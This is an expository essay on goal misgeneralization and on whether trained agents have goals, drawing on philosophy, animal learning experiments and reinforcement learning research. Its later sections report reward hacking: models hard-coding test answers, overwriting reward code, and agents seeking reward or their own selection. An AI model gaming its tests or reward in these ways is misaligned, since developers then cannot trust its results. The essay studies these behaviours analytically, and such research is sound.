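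The method requires a sample of the new situations before the agent acts in them, and the intended goal has to be among the candidates. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers will find it hard to check how it found the right two hypotheses.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model may contain enough information about ordinary human purposes to identify the cheese as the intended goal of a mouse in a maze. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this on the cheese maze with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They trained an agent for two-thirds of the planned 75 million steps, with the cheese in a region near the top right corner. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and a sample of the agent's paths, and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80 per cent of queries, the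 response included the problem that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

Following GPT-4's suggestion, Nait El Barj and Sautory put the agent in mazes with the cheese at random places and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 then compared the attempts in pairs and chose the better one in each. It tended to favour whichever attempt came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences. For the last third of the agent's training, they replaced the original reward with this model but kept the original mazes, where the cheese was near the corner.

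For seven of the ten region sizes, the agent generalised better than an ordinary agent trained only on the original reward. For the other three, it did about equally well. The gain was largest for size 4. With large regions, the ordinary agent already learned to look for the cheese, so there was less to correct. When Nait El Barj and Sautory gave the original reward and the reward model equal weight, the improvement disappeared for regions smaller than 4.

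GPT-4 was better at judging the mouse's behaviour than at solving the mazes itself. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, but it solved only 10 per cent of the mazes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better at both.

The experiment assumes that a designer can create new mazes and watch the agent in them, but cannot compute the true reward there. Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that if the designer could compute it, continuing to train the agent in the new mazes would be simpler. Their method also gave no improvement for a region of size 1. The reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese was away from the corner, but the agent then trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner.

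## What acting for the sake of a goal means

People naturally describe the CoinRun agent as trying to get to the right, or the mouse as heading for its corner because it wants to be there. These descriptions explain behaviour by what it is for. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. A ball in a bowl also ends up in the same place every time, but nobody thinks it rolls in order to get to the bottom. Philosophers have developed accounts of teleology to state this difference, but the accounts conflict on whether simple machines and trained policies that no longer learn act for the sake of a goal.

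### Correction by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call the behaviour of an animal or machine purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition, such as contact with a target. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful even though its maker built it for a purpose.

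"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The object responds to its distance from the goal, called the error, by acting to reduce it. A target-seeking torpedo fits this account because it changes course when its target does. A cat chasing a mouse also fits, although the cat also predicts where the mouse will be and runs towards that place.

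A system guided by feedback can still miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a badly tuned machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's purpose is clear even though the movement fails.

Teleology had a bad reputation largely because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. The feedback account also avoids this objection, because an error signal exists before the movement it corrects.

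Fast movements fit the account less well. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that its eyes cannot guide the movement once the strike has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore class the strike as purposeful but not teleological, although the snake strikes in order to catch the frog. A similar problem arises when the goal is missing. A robot searching for a coin in an empty corridor receives no signals from a coin, so its distance from one cannot guide its steps.

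An observer can also mistake a fixed habit for feedback. Suppose the corridor robot's policy is to step right on every square. If somebody moves the robot back three squares, it walks right again and reaches the wall, as if it had corrected an error. But it would step right whatever its distance from the wall.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its effects

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account that does not depend on feedback. On his analysis, behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if:

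1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The snake's strike now counts as acting for the sake of a goal, because striking tends to catch frogs, and snakes strike as they do because it tends to catch prey. The ball in the bowl meets only the first condition, since gravity would pull it to the bottom regardless of the effects of being there.

Operant behaviour is behaviour that an animal learns through its consequences, such as pressing a lever that delivers food. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defends Ringen's 1976 claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed on Wright's analysis. But the paper also finds signs that the everyday idea of goal-directedness is closely connected with belief and desire, which may count against Ringen's claim.

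Wright's conditions work badly for impossible goals. Someone may spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but nothing they do tends to produce one, so their work fails the first condition.

The corridor raises a different difficulty, which is that the "because" in the second condition can refer to the past. In training, touching the coin caused every reward and the wall caused none, so the robot steps right because stepping right led to the coin. On this historical reading, its behaviour in the training corridor is for the sake of the coin and not the wall, even though the rewards alone could never have distinguished the two. But the same robot will walk away from the coin once the designer moves it. The history shows what training rewarded, but it can't be used to predict what the robot will do in new conditions.

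### Belief and present worth

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues define goal-directed action in terms of belief and desire. They count an action as goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge that the action causes a certain outcome and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. Someone walking to the kitchen for coffee meets both conditions if they wouldn't go if they knew the tin was empty, or if they had lost their taste for coffee.

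This definition covers goals that are missing or impossible, since a person can act on a false belief. Routine actions are harder to fit. A driver who takes the same turn to work every morning may also take it by mistake on a day off. On a working day, the driver seems to turn for the sake of getting to work, but if they would have turned even without that goal, the action counts as a habit under Dickinson's criteria.

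An animal can value an outcome differently at different times even when its surroundings stay the same. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a rat in a maze that prefers paths to food when it is hungry and paths to water when it is thirsty. They define a goal as a ranking of experience distributions, which specify how likely each sequence of actions and observations is. Some differences do not matter under such a ranking. All routes to the park are equivalent to someone who only wants to get there, but someone who also wants a coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café.

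### Outcome devaluation

Dickinson's definition leads to two laboratory tests. In one, called outcome devaluation, an experimenter makes the outcome less valuable to the animal and checks whether the animal still performs the action.

Adams and Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then the rats ate both kinds with no opportunity to press, and after one kind, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned by pressing, and others the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but they received no food.

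The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

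A learner that only stores a value for pressing would instead press as often as before, at least until many unrewarded presses had lowered that value. The value came from the pellets it had earned, and nothing that happened while the lever was unavailable would have changed it.

Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced rats' lever pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had little effect after 500. With enough practice, the same action had apparently become a habit.

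But a rat that fails the test is not always acting out of habit. In later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson trained hungry rats and tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats kept pressing as before unless they had previously eaten the food while full. They apparently had to learn from experience that the food was worth less in that state. A rat can therefore press for the sake of the food while relying on an outdated estimate of its worth.

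### Contingency degradation

The other test changes the connection between the action and the outcome. Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of food in any second when it presses the lever and no chance when it does not. The difference is:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter then adds free food, so the chance of food is 5 per cent whether or not the rat presses. Pressing still precedes food as often as before, but ΔP is now 0. Rats in experiments of this kind press less.

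Free food might make a rat work less simply because the rat is less hungry or busy eating. A stricter design therefore gives the rat two actions that earn different foods and provides only one of those foods free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the free food.

This result is weaker evidence of knowledge about consequences than the devaluation result. The animal keeps receiving food while the experimenter degrades the contingency, so ordinary trial-and-error learning has time to work. A learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting would come to value both equally, and could stop preferring the lever without predicting where pressing leads.

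### Habits, plans and two kinds of learning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan connected this work on animals to reinforcement learning. They identified habits with model-free learning, which relies on stored values, and goal-directed action with model-based learning. A model-based learner passes the devaluation test because it predicts that pressing leads to the pellet and calculates the value of pressing from the pellet's current value, which is now too low to make pressing worthwhile.

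They also proposed an explanation of why practice turns actions into habits. Model-based learning makes good use of a little experience, but searching through long chains of consequences takes a lot of work and introduces errors. Stored values are quick to use but need much more experience to become accurate. In their model, the brain estimates the uncertainty of both and follows the one that is more certain. Planning therefore controls an action when it is new, and stored values take over once it is well practised, as in Adams's experiment.

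The model was designed to explain results that psychologists already had, so its fit with Adams's finding is not an independent test. The mapping also does not specify where a planner gets its evaluations. For a rat, the value of food depends on hunger and past illness. An artificial planner may evaluate outcomes with a reward model learned in training, and that model can fail to match what the designer wants.

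### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) turns the idea of acting for a reason into a test that does not require access to beliefs or desires. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as an engineer could, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

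Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
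- choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes where it chose only a quarter of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the new ice should then choose left to slide right, while a mouse that only has a habit of choosing right would keep choosing right.

Kenton and colleagues also test whether an agent wants something for its own sake or only as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. A researcher could apply the same test to the agent that hoarded keys by letting it learn in mazes where chests open without keys, then changing how it picks keys up. If the agent still adapted its behaviour to get the keys, they would no longer be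 just a means of opening chests.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that applies in a single episode, after the mouse has settled on its behaviour, from one that lasts through many episodes. Only the lasting change can show that a system adapts, because the system has a chance to learn about it.

By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues would still count a working thermostat as teleological, because it acts on the difference between the actual and desired temperatures. Kenton and colleagues look instead at whether a system would change its method of correction if that method stopped working. The thermostat and its designers together form an agent, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built the thermostat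 differently.

They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, where a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent but the training process is. This fits what happened in CoinRun. The trained policy did not adapt when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, but the training process did respond to where the coins were. When some coins were in random places during training, it produced a policy that looked for them.

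Which goal a system acts for also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple actor–critic as two agents with different objectives. The critic tries to make its estimate match the reward, and the actor tries to choose the action that the critic rates most highly. If the effects of the actions changed but the critic's ratings stayed the same, the actor would have no reason to adapt. Treated as one system, however, the pair does try to influence the state of the world and the reward.

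Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent and objective correctly, but only under strong assumptions. These include that each agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes, and that the experimenter can make every kind of change required. Trained networks rarely choose optimally after every change, and researchers can rarely make all the required changes outside a simulator.

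### Intended outcomes and side effects

An action has many effects, and only some of them are reasons for doing it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a way to identify those reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed without it.

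The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y as they would be under π]

U is the agent's utility, a number for how much it values the result, and E is the expected value. Every outcome in Y must be necessary for the comparison, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car. Y can contain several outcomes, because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help others, impress friends and pay less tax, but not give if it brought only one of these benefits.

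Suppose a robot in the training corridor values touching the coin at 1 and everything else at 0. Going right has a utility of 1, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the robot were guaranteed to touch the coin whatever it did, staying put would also have a utility of 1, so the robot intends to touch the coin. If it were guaranteed only to have a wall beside it, staying put would still have a utility of 0, so being beside a wall is a side effect. The robot intends to arrive on the tenth square as a means, because if it were guaranteed to arrive there, it would also touch the coin.

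This calculation requires knowing the robot's utility function and its beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an outcome counts as intended if the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change and deviates from its default policy only to gain utility.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. When they put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it still headed for the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places changed its path, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. A stricter test would give the agent the coin whatever it did, since putting the coin nearby does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it. The result also does not establish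 what the standard agent did intend, if a frozen policy can intend anything.

The behavioural test can mislead when the intervention changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence also named the explosive, which may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request, or how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

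### Attributing a goal to any behaviour

If an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system, almost none of the system's behaviour can count against the attribution. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals is a stance an observer can take towards it.

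An observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment that reacts to the system's actions and in which an event called success can happen. If the system's behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment, the observer may describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and aiming for success. The imagined environment does not have to resemble the real one.

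For any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which it is the only optimal behaviour. The proof constructs an environment where a single departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A robot that always steps right is therefore rational if it believes that one step to the left would have this effect. Behaviour that involves chance can also be optimal, but never the only optimal behaviour, because it mixes deterministic behaviours that would do equally well.

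McGregor and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind are rarely useful, and that their framework does not yet show which attributions are better than others. But the theorem shows that finding some goal that fits an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent is special, because some goal can also be found that fits the behaviour of a rock.

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behavior. A robot that walks right when the coin is on its left might be aiming for the wall. Or it might be aiming for the coin but believe that real coins are always at the right-hand end and that the one on its left is fake.

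Even an ideal agent's beliefs can be hard to infer from its actions. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that needs to succeed only once and cannot observe whether it has. With probability 0.9 it has already succeeded and is in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not succeeded and is in environment Y, where it needs action B. The agent should choose B, because its choice makes no difference if it has already succeeded. An observer could easily conclude that the agent believed it was in Y, although the probability of that is only 0.1.

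### Three robots in the corridor

Three robots built for the same corridor make the differences between these accounts clearer. In training, all three walk right and touch the coin.

The stored-policy robot steps right on every square and no longer learns.

The reward-model planner correctly predicts the results of its moves and chooses the path with the highest predicted reward. Its reward model assigns 1 to reaching the wall and 0 to the coin, as it might if the robot had first trained at a bare wall. The planner can still update its reward model.

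The coin planner predicts the results of its moves in the same way, but its designer gave it a stored condition, "the coin has been collected". It recognises coins reliably, chooses the shortest path that meets the condition and does not use rewards.

First, the designer moves the coin to the second square and starts each robot on the fifth. The stored-policy robot walks right, as it always does. The reward-model planner also walks right, because it predicts a reward of 1 at the wall and 0 at the coin. The coin planner walks left, toward the coin.

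To make the coin worthless, the designer copies the rat experiment. The designer returns the coin to the right-hand wall of the corridor, then puts each robot for some time in a separate box that contains a coin but no wall, where touching the coin earns 0. This doesn't change the stored-policy robot. It doesn't change the reward-model planner either, because the planner already expected 0 from a coin on its own. Both robots still walk right when they return to the corridor.

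An experimenter who concluded that both robots were acting from habit would be wrong about the planner. If the box contains a bare wall instead, the planner expects a reward of 1 and receives 0, so its estimate for the wall falls. After enough trials, it has no reason to walk right when it returns to the corridor, although it has never practised doing anything else there. The stored-policy robot still walks right. A devaluation test can therefore miss a goal if the experimenter devalues the wrong outcome, such as the intended outcome when the agent has learned a spurious correlation.

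The coin planner keeps collecting coins after either treatment because its stored condition does not depend on reward. If somebody deletes that condition, the planner stops collecting coins at once, whichever square it is on. But if the designer wanted coins only as money and the coins have gone out of circulation, the planner will keep collecting them until somebody intervenes.

The final case starts again with the original robots and the coin at the right-hand wall, but the designer stops rewarding them for reaching the coin. There is also a button by the left-hand gate that gives a reward of 0.5, which the reward-model planner already predicts correctly. With the earlier learning rates of 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall, each unrewarded arrival reduces the planner's prediction by 40 per cent. Ignoring discounting, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.36, which is below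 the button's 0.5, so the planner goes to the button after two unrewarded arrivals.

The stored-policy robot and the coin planner both keep walking to the coin. Only the payment has stopped, so the coin planner is right to do this if the designer still wants coins. A fair contingency test for this planner would be to glue the coin to the floor, so that touching it no longer collected it. Once the planner's world model included the glue, it would look for another way to get the coin or give up.

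| Change | Stored policy | Planner with learned reward model | Planner given "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved to the left | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Goes to the coin |
| Coin alone earns 0 in the box | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Goes to the coin |
| Wall alone earns 0 in the box | Goes to the wall | Loses its reason to go there | Goes to the coin |
| Coin at the wall stops paying | Goes to the wall | Goes to the button after two failures | Goes to the coin |

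### Having a goal and having the intended goal

An agent can act for the sake of a goal that its designer didn't intend. The reward-model planner acts for the sake of reaching the wall by any of the main accounts, even though reaching the wall is a spurious correlate of reward. It would correct its course if somebody pushed it back, and it stops when the wall loses its value. If the designer swapped its controls and let it learn about the change, it would press "left" to move right.

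An agent can also do what the designer wants without being goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. Suppose a designer trains a fourth robot with coins in many places, and its stored policy is to step towards any coin it sees. It uses feedback to find coins reliably in new corridors. But it would fail a devaluation test, because nothing it learned about coins in a separate box would affect its steps until it had practised again in the corridor.

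Moving the coin therefore tests whether the agent's behaviour still serves the intended goal, but not whether the agent is pursuing a different goal. The stored-policy robot and the reward-model planner both walk away from the moved coin, but they act differently when the usual route fails.

Suppose the coin is on the second square, the robot starts on the fifth, and a barrier blocks the seventh. A lever on the third square raises the barrier. The stored-policy robot walks into the barrier and keeps pushing. The reward-model planner turns round, walks to the lever, which is one square from the coin, and raises the barrier. It then goes back to the wall without taking the coin.

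## Whether trained agents have goals

The planner that raises the barrier and then ignores the coin has a goal because its designer built it to compare predicted outcomes. Nobody designs the inside of a trained neural network this way. Training adjusts many parameters until the network earns a high reward, and the finished network could work like the planner, the stored policy or something else.

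The training process and the trained policy therefore need separate descriptions. Training selects for reward, but the resulting policy might aim at reward, a proxy such as the wall, or the intended goal, or it might have no goal.

### Optimised and optimising

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Engineers have optimised bottle caps for a purpose, but a bottle cap pursues no objective. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans do pursue objectives, but mostly ones other than replication. Mikulik remarks that if people cared about replication itself, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular.

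A trained policy could resemble either case. Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to find the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red. The designer then freezes the policy and moves the agent to mazes with blue exit doors and red objects. The agent might still find the exit, go reliably to the red objects, or twitch and walk into walls. An agent that finds the exit and one that finds red objects could have received the same rewards in training, so Mikulik concludes that any difference in their goals must lie in their policies.

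Mikulik also argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy makes each decision without access to the reward signal, and nothing can pursue what it cannot directly access. The last claim is too strong, since people save money for grandchildren they will never meet. A policy could similarly represent reward and choose actions by their predicted effect on it. Knowing that a particular policy was trained with reward is not enough to tell whether it does this.

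Mikulik describes two ways to investigate a system's objective. Researchers can infer it from the outcomes that the system's decisions lead to, or look inside the system and work out what algorithm it runs. The CoinRun experiment with the permeable wall used the agent's behaviour, while the readings from its critic came closer to looking inside. Mikulik prefers the internal approach because it explains more, but admits that nobody has a good way to define an internal goal precisely.

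### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents will usually not pursue reward for its own sake. He treats reward as an event that changes a network, not as a statement of what is good. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing images of rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and steer the arm. The update can strengthen reward-seeking only if the network was already predicting reward and acting on the prediction.

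Turner compares reward to the colour of the room. A robot that works in a blue room could in principle learn to put rubbish away in order to see a blue wall, and he asks why anyone would consider that possibility, or the possibility that it learns to do so in order to get reward. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the CoinRun agents did come to rely on an irrelevant regularity. A network may be unlikely to single out blue walls or reward, but the learning rule doesn't exclude either.

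Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. In the corridor, an agent that wants the coin gets exactly as much reward as an agent that wants the reward, so selection does not favor the reward-seeker. This is his answer to a common counterargument, that training selects agents with high reward and so will eventually produce agents that seek reward.

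This answer works only while the button presses perfectly match the task. Suppose the person with the button makes predictable mistakes in 3 of every 100 episodes, rewarding a wrong action instead of the right one. An agent that always does the task earns 97 rewards, while an agent that does whatever gets the button pressed earns 100. Selection would then favour the reward-seeker, if the network could predict the presses. Turner allows for a related effect, in which reward-seeking could help in every task in a broad mix, whereas skill at mazes helps only in mazes.

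Turner's opponents can also cite convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, and that policy might include seizing the button. But the theorems hold only if the agent explores thoroughly, since an agent that never presses the button receives no update for pressing it. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

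### The objection from planning

Critics object that Turner's essay leaves out the agents that matter, because his 2023 note limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Critics cite AlphaZero, which chooses board-game moves by searching ahead, and expect advanced agents to plan as well.

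*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes a simple algorithm, R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the expected reward in each state. Before acting, it calculates the total expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence. A robot running R-Max will head for a state in which it presses its own reward button if its tables include that state and give it a high enough expected reward.

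Turner's point about what an update strengthens does not apply to R-Max, because its programmers wrote the comparison of rewards into the algorithm. The critics are right about such agents. But the entries in the table are estimates, so R-Max can still go wrong in the same way as the reward-model planner.

Large language models are harder to classify. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which the note covers, but a model can learn to plan in the text it writes before answering. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining.

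### Whether reward hacking settles the matter

Some critics say that language models already aim for reward, citing models that earn high scores without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead write code that just returns the answers the tests check for.

Turner has since replied that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. The other is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. He says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming. A model that hard-codes the expected answers might be aiming to pass the tests, or it might be repeating a trick that training reinforced. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes wanting reward from rote patterns such as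 hard-coding the answers to faulty test cases.

Given this distinction, reward hacking is not enough to show that an agent seeks reward. The agent may still do so, because an agent that sought reward would also write in the expected answers if that scored best.

Turner used to argue that reward could not become a system's main goal because the system would learn other goals before it had any concept of reward. He has dropped this argument because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Computations about reward can therefore exist when reinforcement learning starts, and it could strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

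### What would separate the explanations

High reward in training can't show whether an agent has goals. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, different people have predicted that powerful systems will seek reward, follow a combination of context-dependent patterns or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for all three predictions is that such a system would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

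Making the agent choose between the task and the reward would distinguish several of these possibilities. Suppose the corridor robot enters a new room and learns that touching a coin there gives a reward of 0, while standing on a metal plate gives a reward of 1. A robot that seeks coins goes to the coin, one that seeks reward goes to the plate, and one that seeks walls goes to the nearest wall. A robot following a stored policy steps right regardless of what is in the room. The test works only if the robot knows the reward for each option. Otherwise, it might go to the coin in a mistaken attempt to get reward.

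Turner has set similar conditions for counting his prediction as wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward, a system would have to prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. It would have to do so in more than 70 per cent of clear choices, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. A stricter version requires evidence that the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and not from imitating stories about reward-seeking machines. The same result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI would be one example of such evidence.

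Even an agent that passed the 70 per cent mark might want reward only as a means to something else. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that wants its policy to be selected for use after training. It would usually take the reward, because developers tend to keep policies that score well. To detect such an agent, an experimenter would have to offer a choice in which giving up reward made selection more likely.

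A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of its goals. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, or describing reward as a means to some other end.

### Goals from a history of learning

According to Butlin, a system can have a goal without representing one, but it must have the right kind of history. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action if learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them. Its visual system already had a state that occurred when red pellets were in view, and learning made that state cause pecking because it indicated red pellets.

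Butlin objects that this theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs, learns to output "panda" because one of its internal patterns correlates with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to pursue anything. Butlin argues that AlexNet differs from a system with goals because its outputs do not affect which picture comes next, and its training would not take such an effect into account if there were one.

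A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it observes next, and its learning rule responds to this. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent if learning has shaped its outputs and that learning was sensitive to how an output contributes to later reward, which he calls instrumental value. In his sense, all agents have goals and nothing else does. A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent by this definition, because its predictions in training never change the text it sees next.

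The robot with a stored policy of stepping right on every square is a hard case for this account. It acts from habit and would fail a devaluation test. Butlin would still count it as an agent, because a frozen system, one that no longer learns, still produces outputs that the right kind of learning selected. Kenton and colleagues concluded that systems with frozen policies are not agents.

Suppose someone builds a second robot by supervised learning, labelling every square "right". Both robots step right on every square for as long as they run. On Butlin's account, only the first has a goal, because nothing in the second robot's training was sensitive to where a step leads. No test of the finished robots could reveal this difference. Butlin accepts this consequence because he thinks agency depends on history as well as present dispositions.

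Such a history provides a standard of success. A heart that stops pumping blood has malfunctioned, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. In the same way, the stored-policy robot fails when it walks away from a moved coin, because learning selected its steps for leading to reward. Butlin says explicitly that he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind or to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. His conclusion that reinforcement learners have goals is therefore compatible with Turner's claim that they do not seek reward, and it does not help predict where the robot will go.

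### A probability of being an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a measure that depends only on behaviour. An observer tries to explain a system's path in two ways. A device is a rule that links what the system senses to what it does, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An agent is a goal together with a tendency to take the best action towards it, apart from occasional slips. The observer averages over many possible devices to get the probability of the path if the system is a device, and over many possible goals to get its probability if the system is an agent. These averages are the device mixture and the agent mixture. If both kinds of system are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

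P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Describing AlphaGo's policy network as a device would require a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think it makes sense to describe the network as an agent, even though it reacts to each position without searching ahead.

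In one test of the measure, an object moved through a small grid containing four balloons. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. The measure also classified an object that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. It classified an object that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

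Langosco and colleagues used this measure to define goal misgeneralization as a case where a policy earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability than the device mixture does. They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

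| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure separates an incapable policy from one that competently goes to the wrong place. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with rules they wrote, not with trained networks, and the rule for misgeneralization was to take the shortest route to the old goal. The result shows that the measure can distinguish clear cases, but not how it would classify the agents they trained on CoinRun.

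The answer also depends on which explanations the observer allows. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, an object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer classified it as an agent when agents could change goals, but the device explanation fitted better when each agent had to keep a single goal.

The corridor shows how sensitive the measure is. Suppose the robot starts on the second square and takes eight steps right. The observer considers two goals, the right-hand end and the left-hand end, and treats every rate of slipping as equally likely. Averaging over those rates gives the path a probability of 1/9. If the observer describes a device as stepping right with a fixed but unknown probability, the path's average probability is also 1/9, so the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.5.

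The observer might instead let the device react separately to an empty square and to a coin in front of it. The seven steps towards an empty square then together have a probability of 1/8, and the final step towards the coin has a probability of 1/2, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/16. The probability that the robot is an agent rises to (1/9)/(1/9 + 1/16) = 0.64, although it has made the same moves.

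Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence because they measure how useful it is for a given observer to treat a system as an agent. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful list of goals is hard to write and that the calculation becomes infeasible in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

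### What a learned goal is about

Suppose a trained robot does have a goal. If the coin and the wall were always in the same place during training, its goal might be to reach the coin, the wall, or a coin at the wall. It might also be to reach a coin or a wall, in which case either would be enough.

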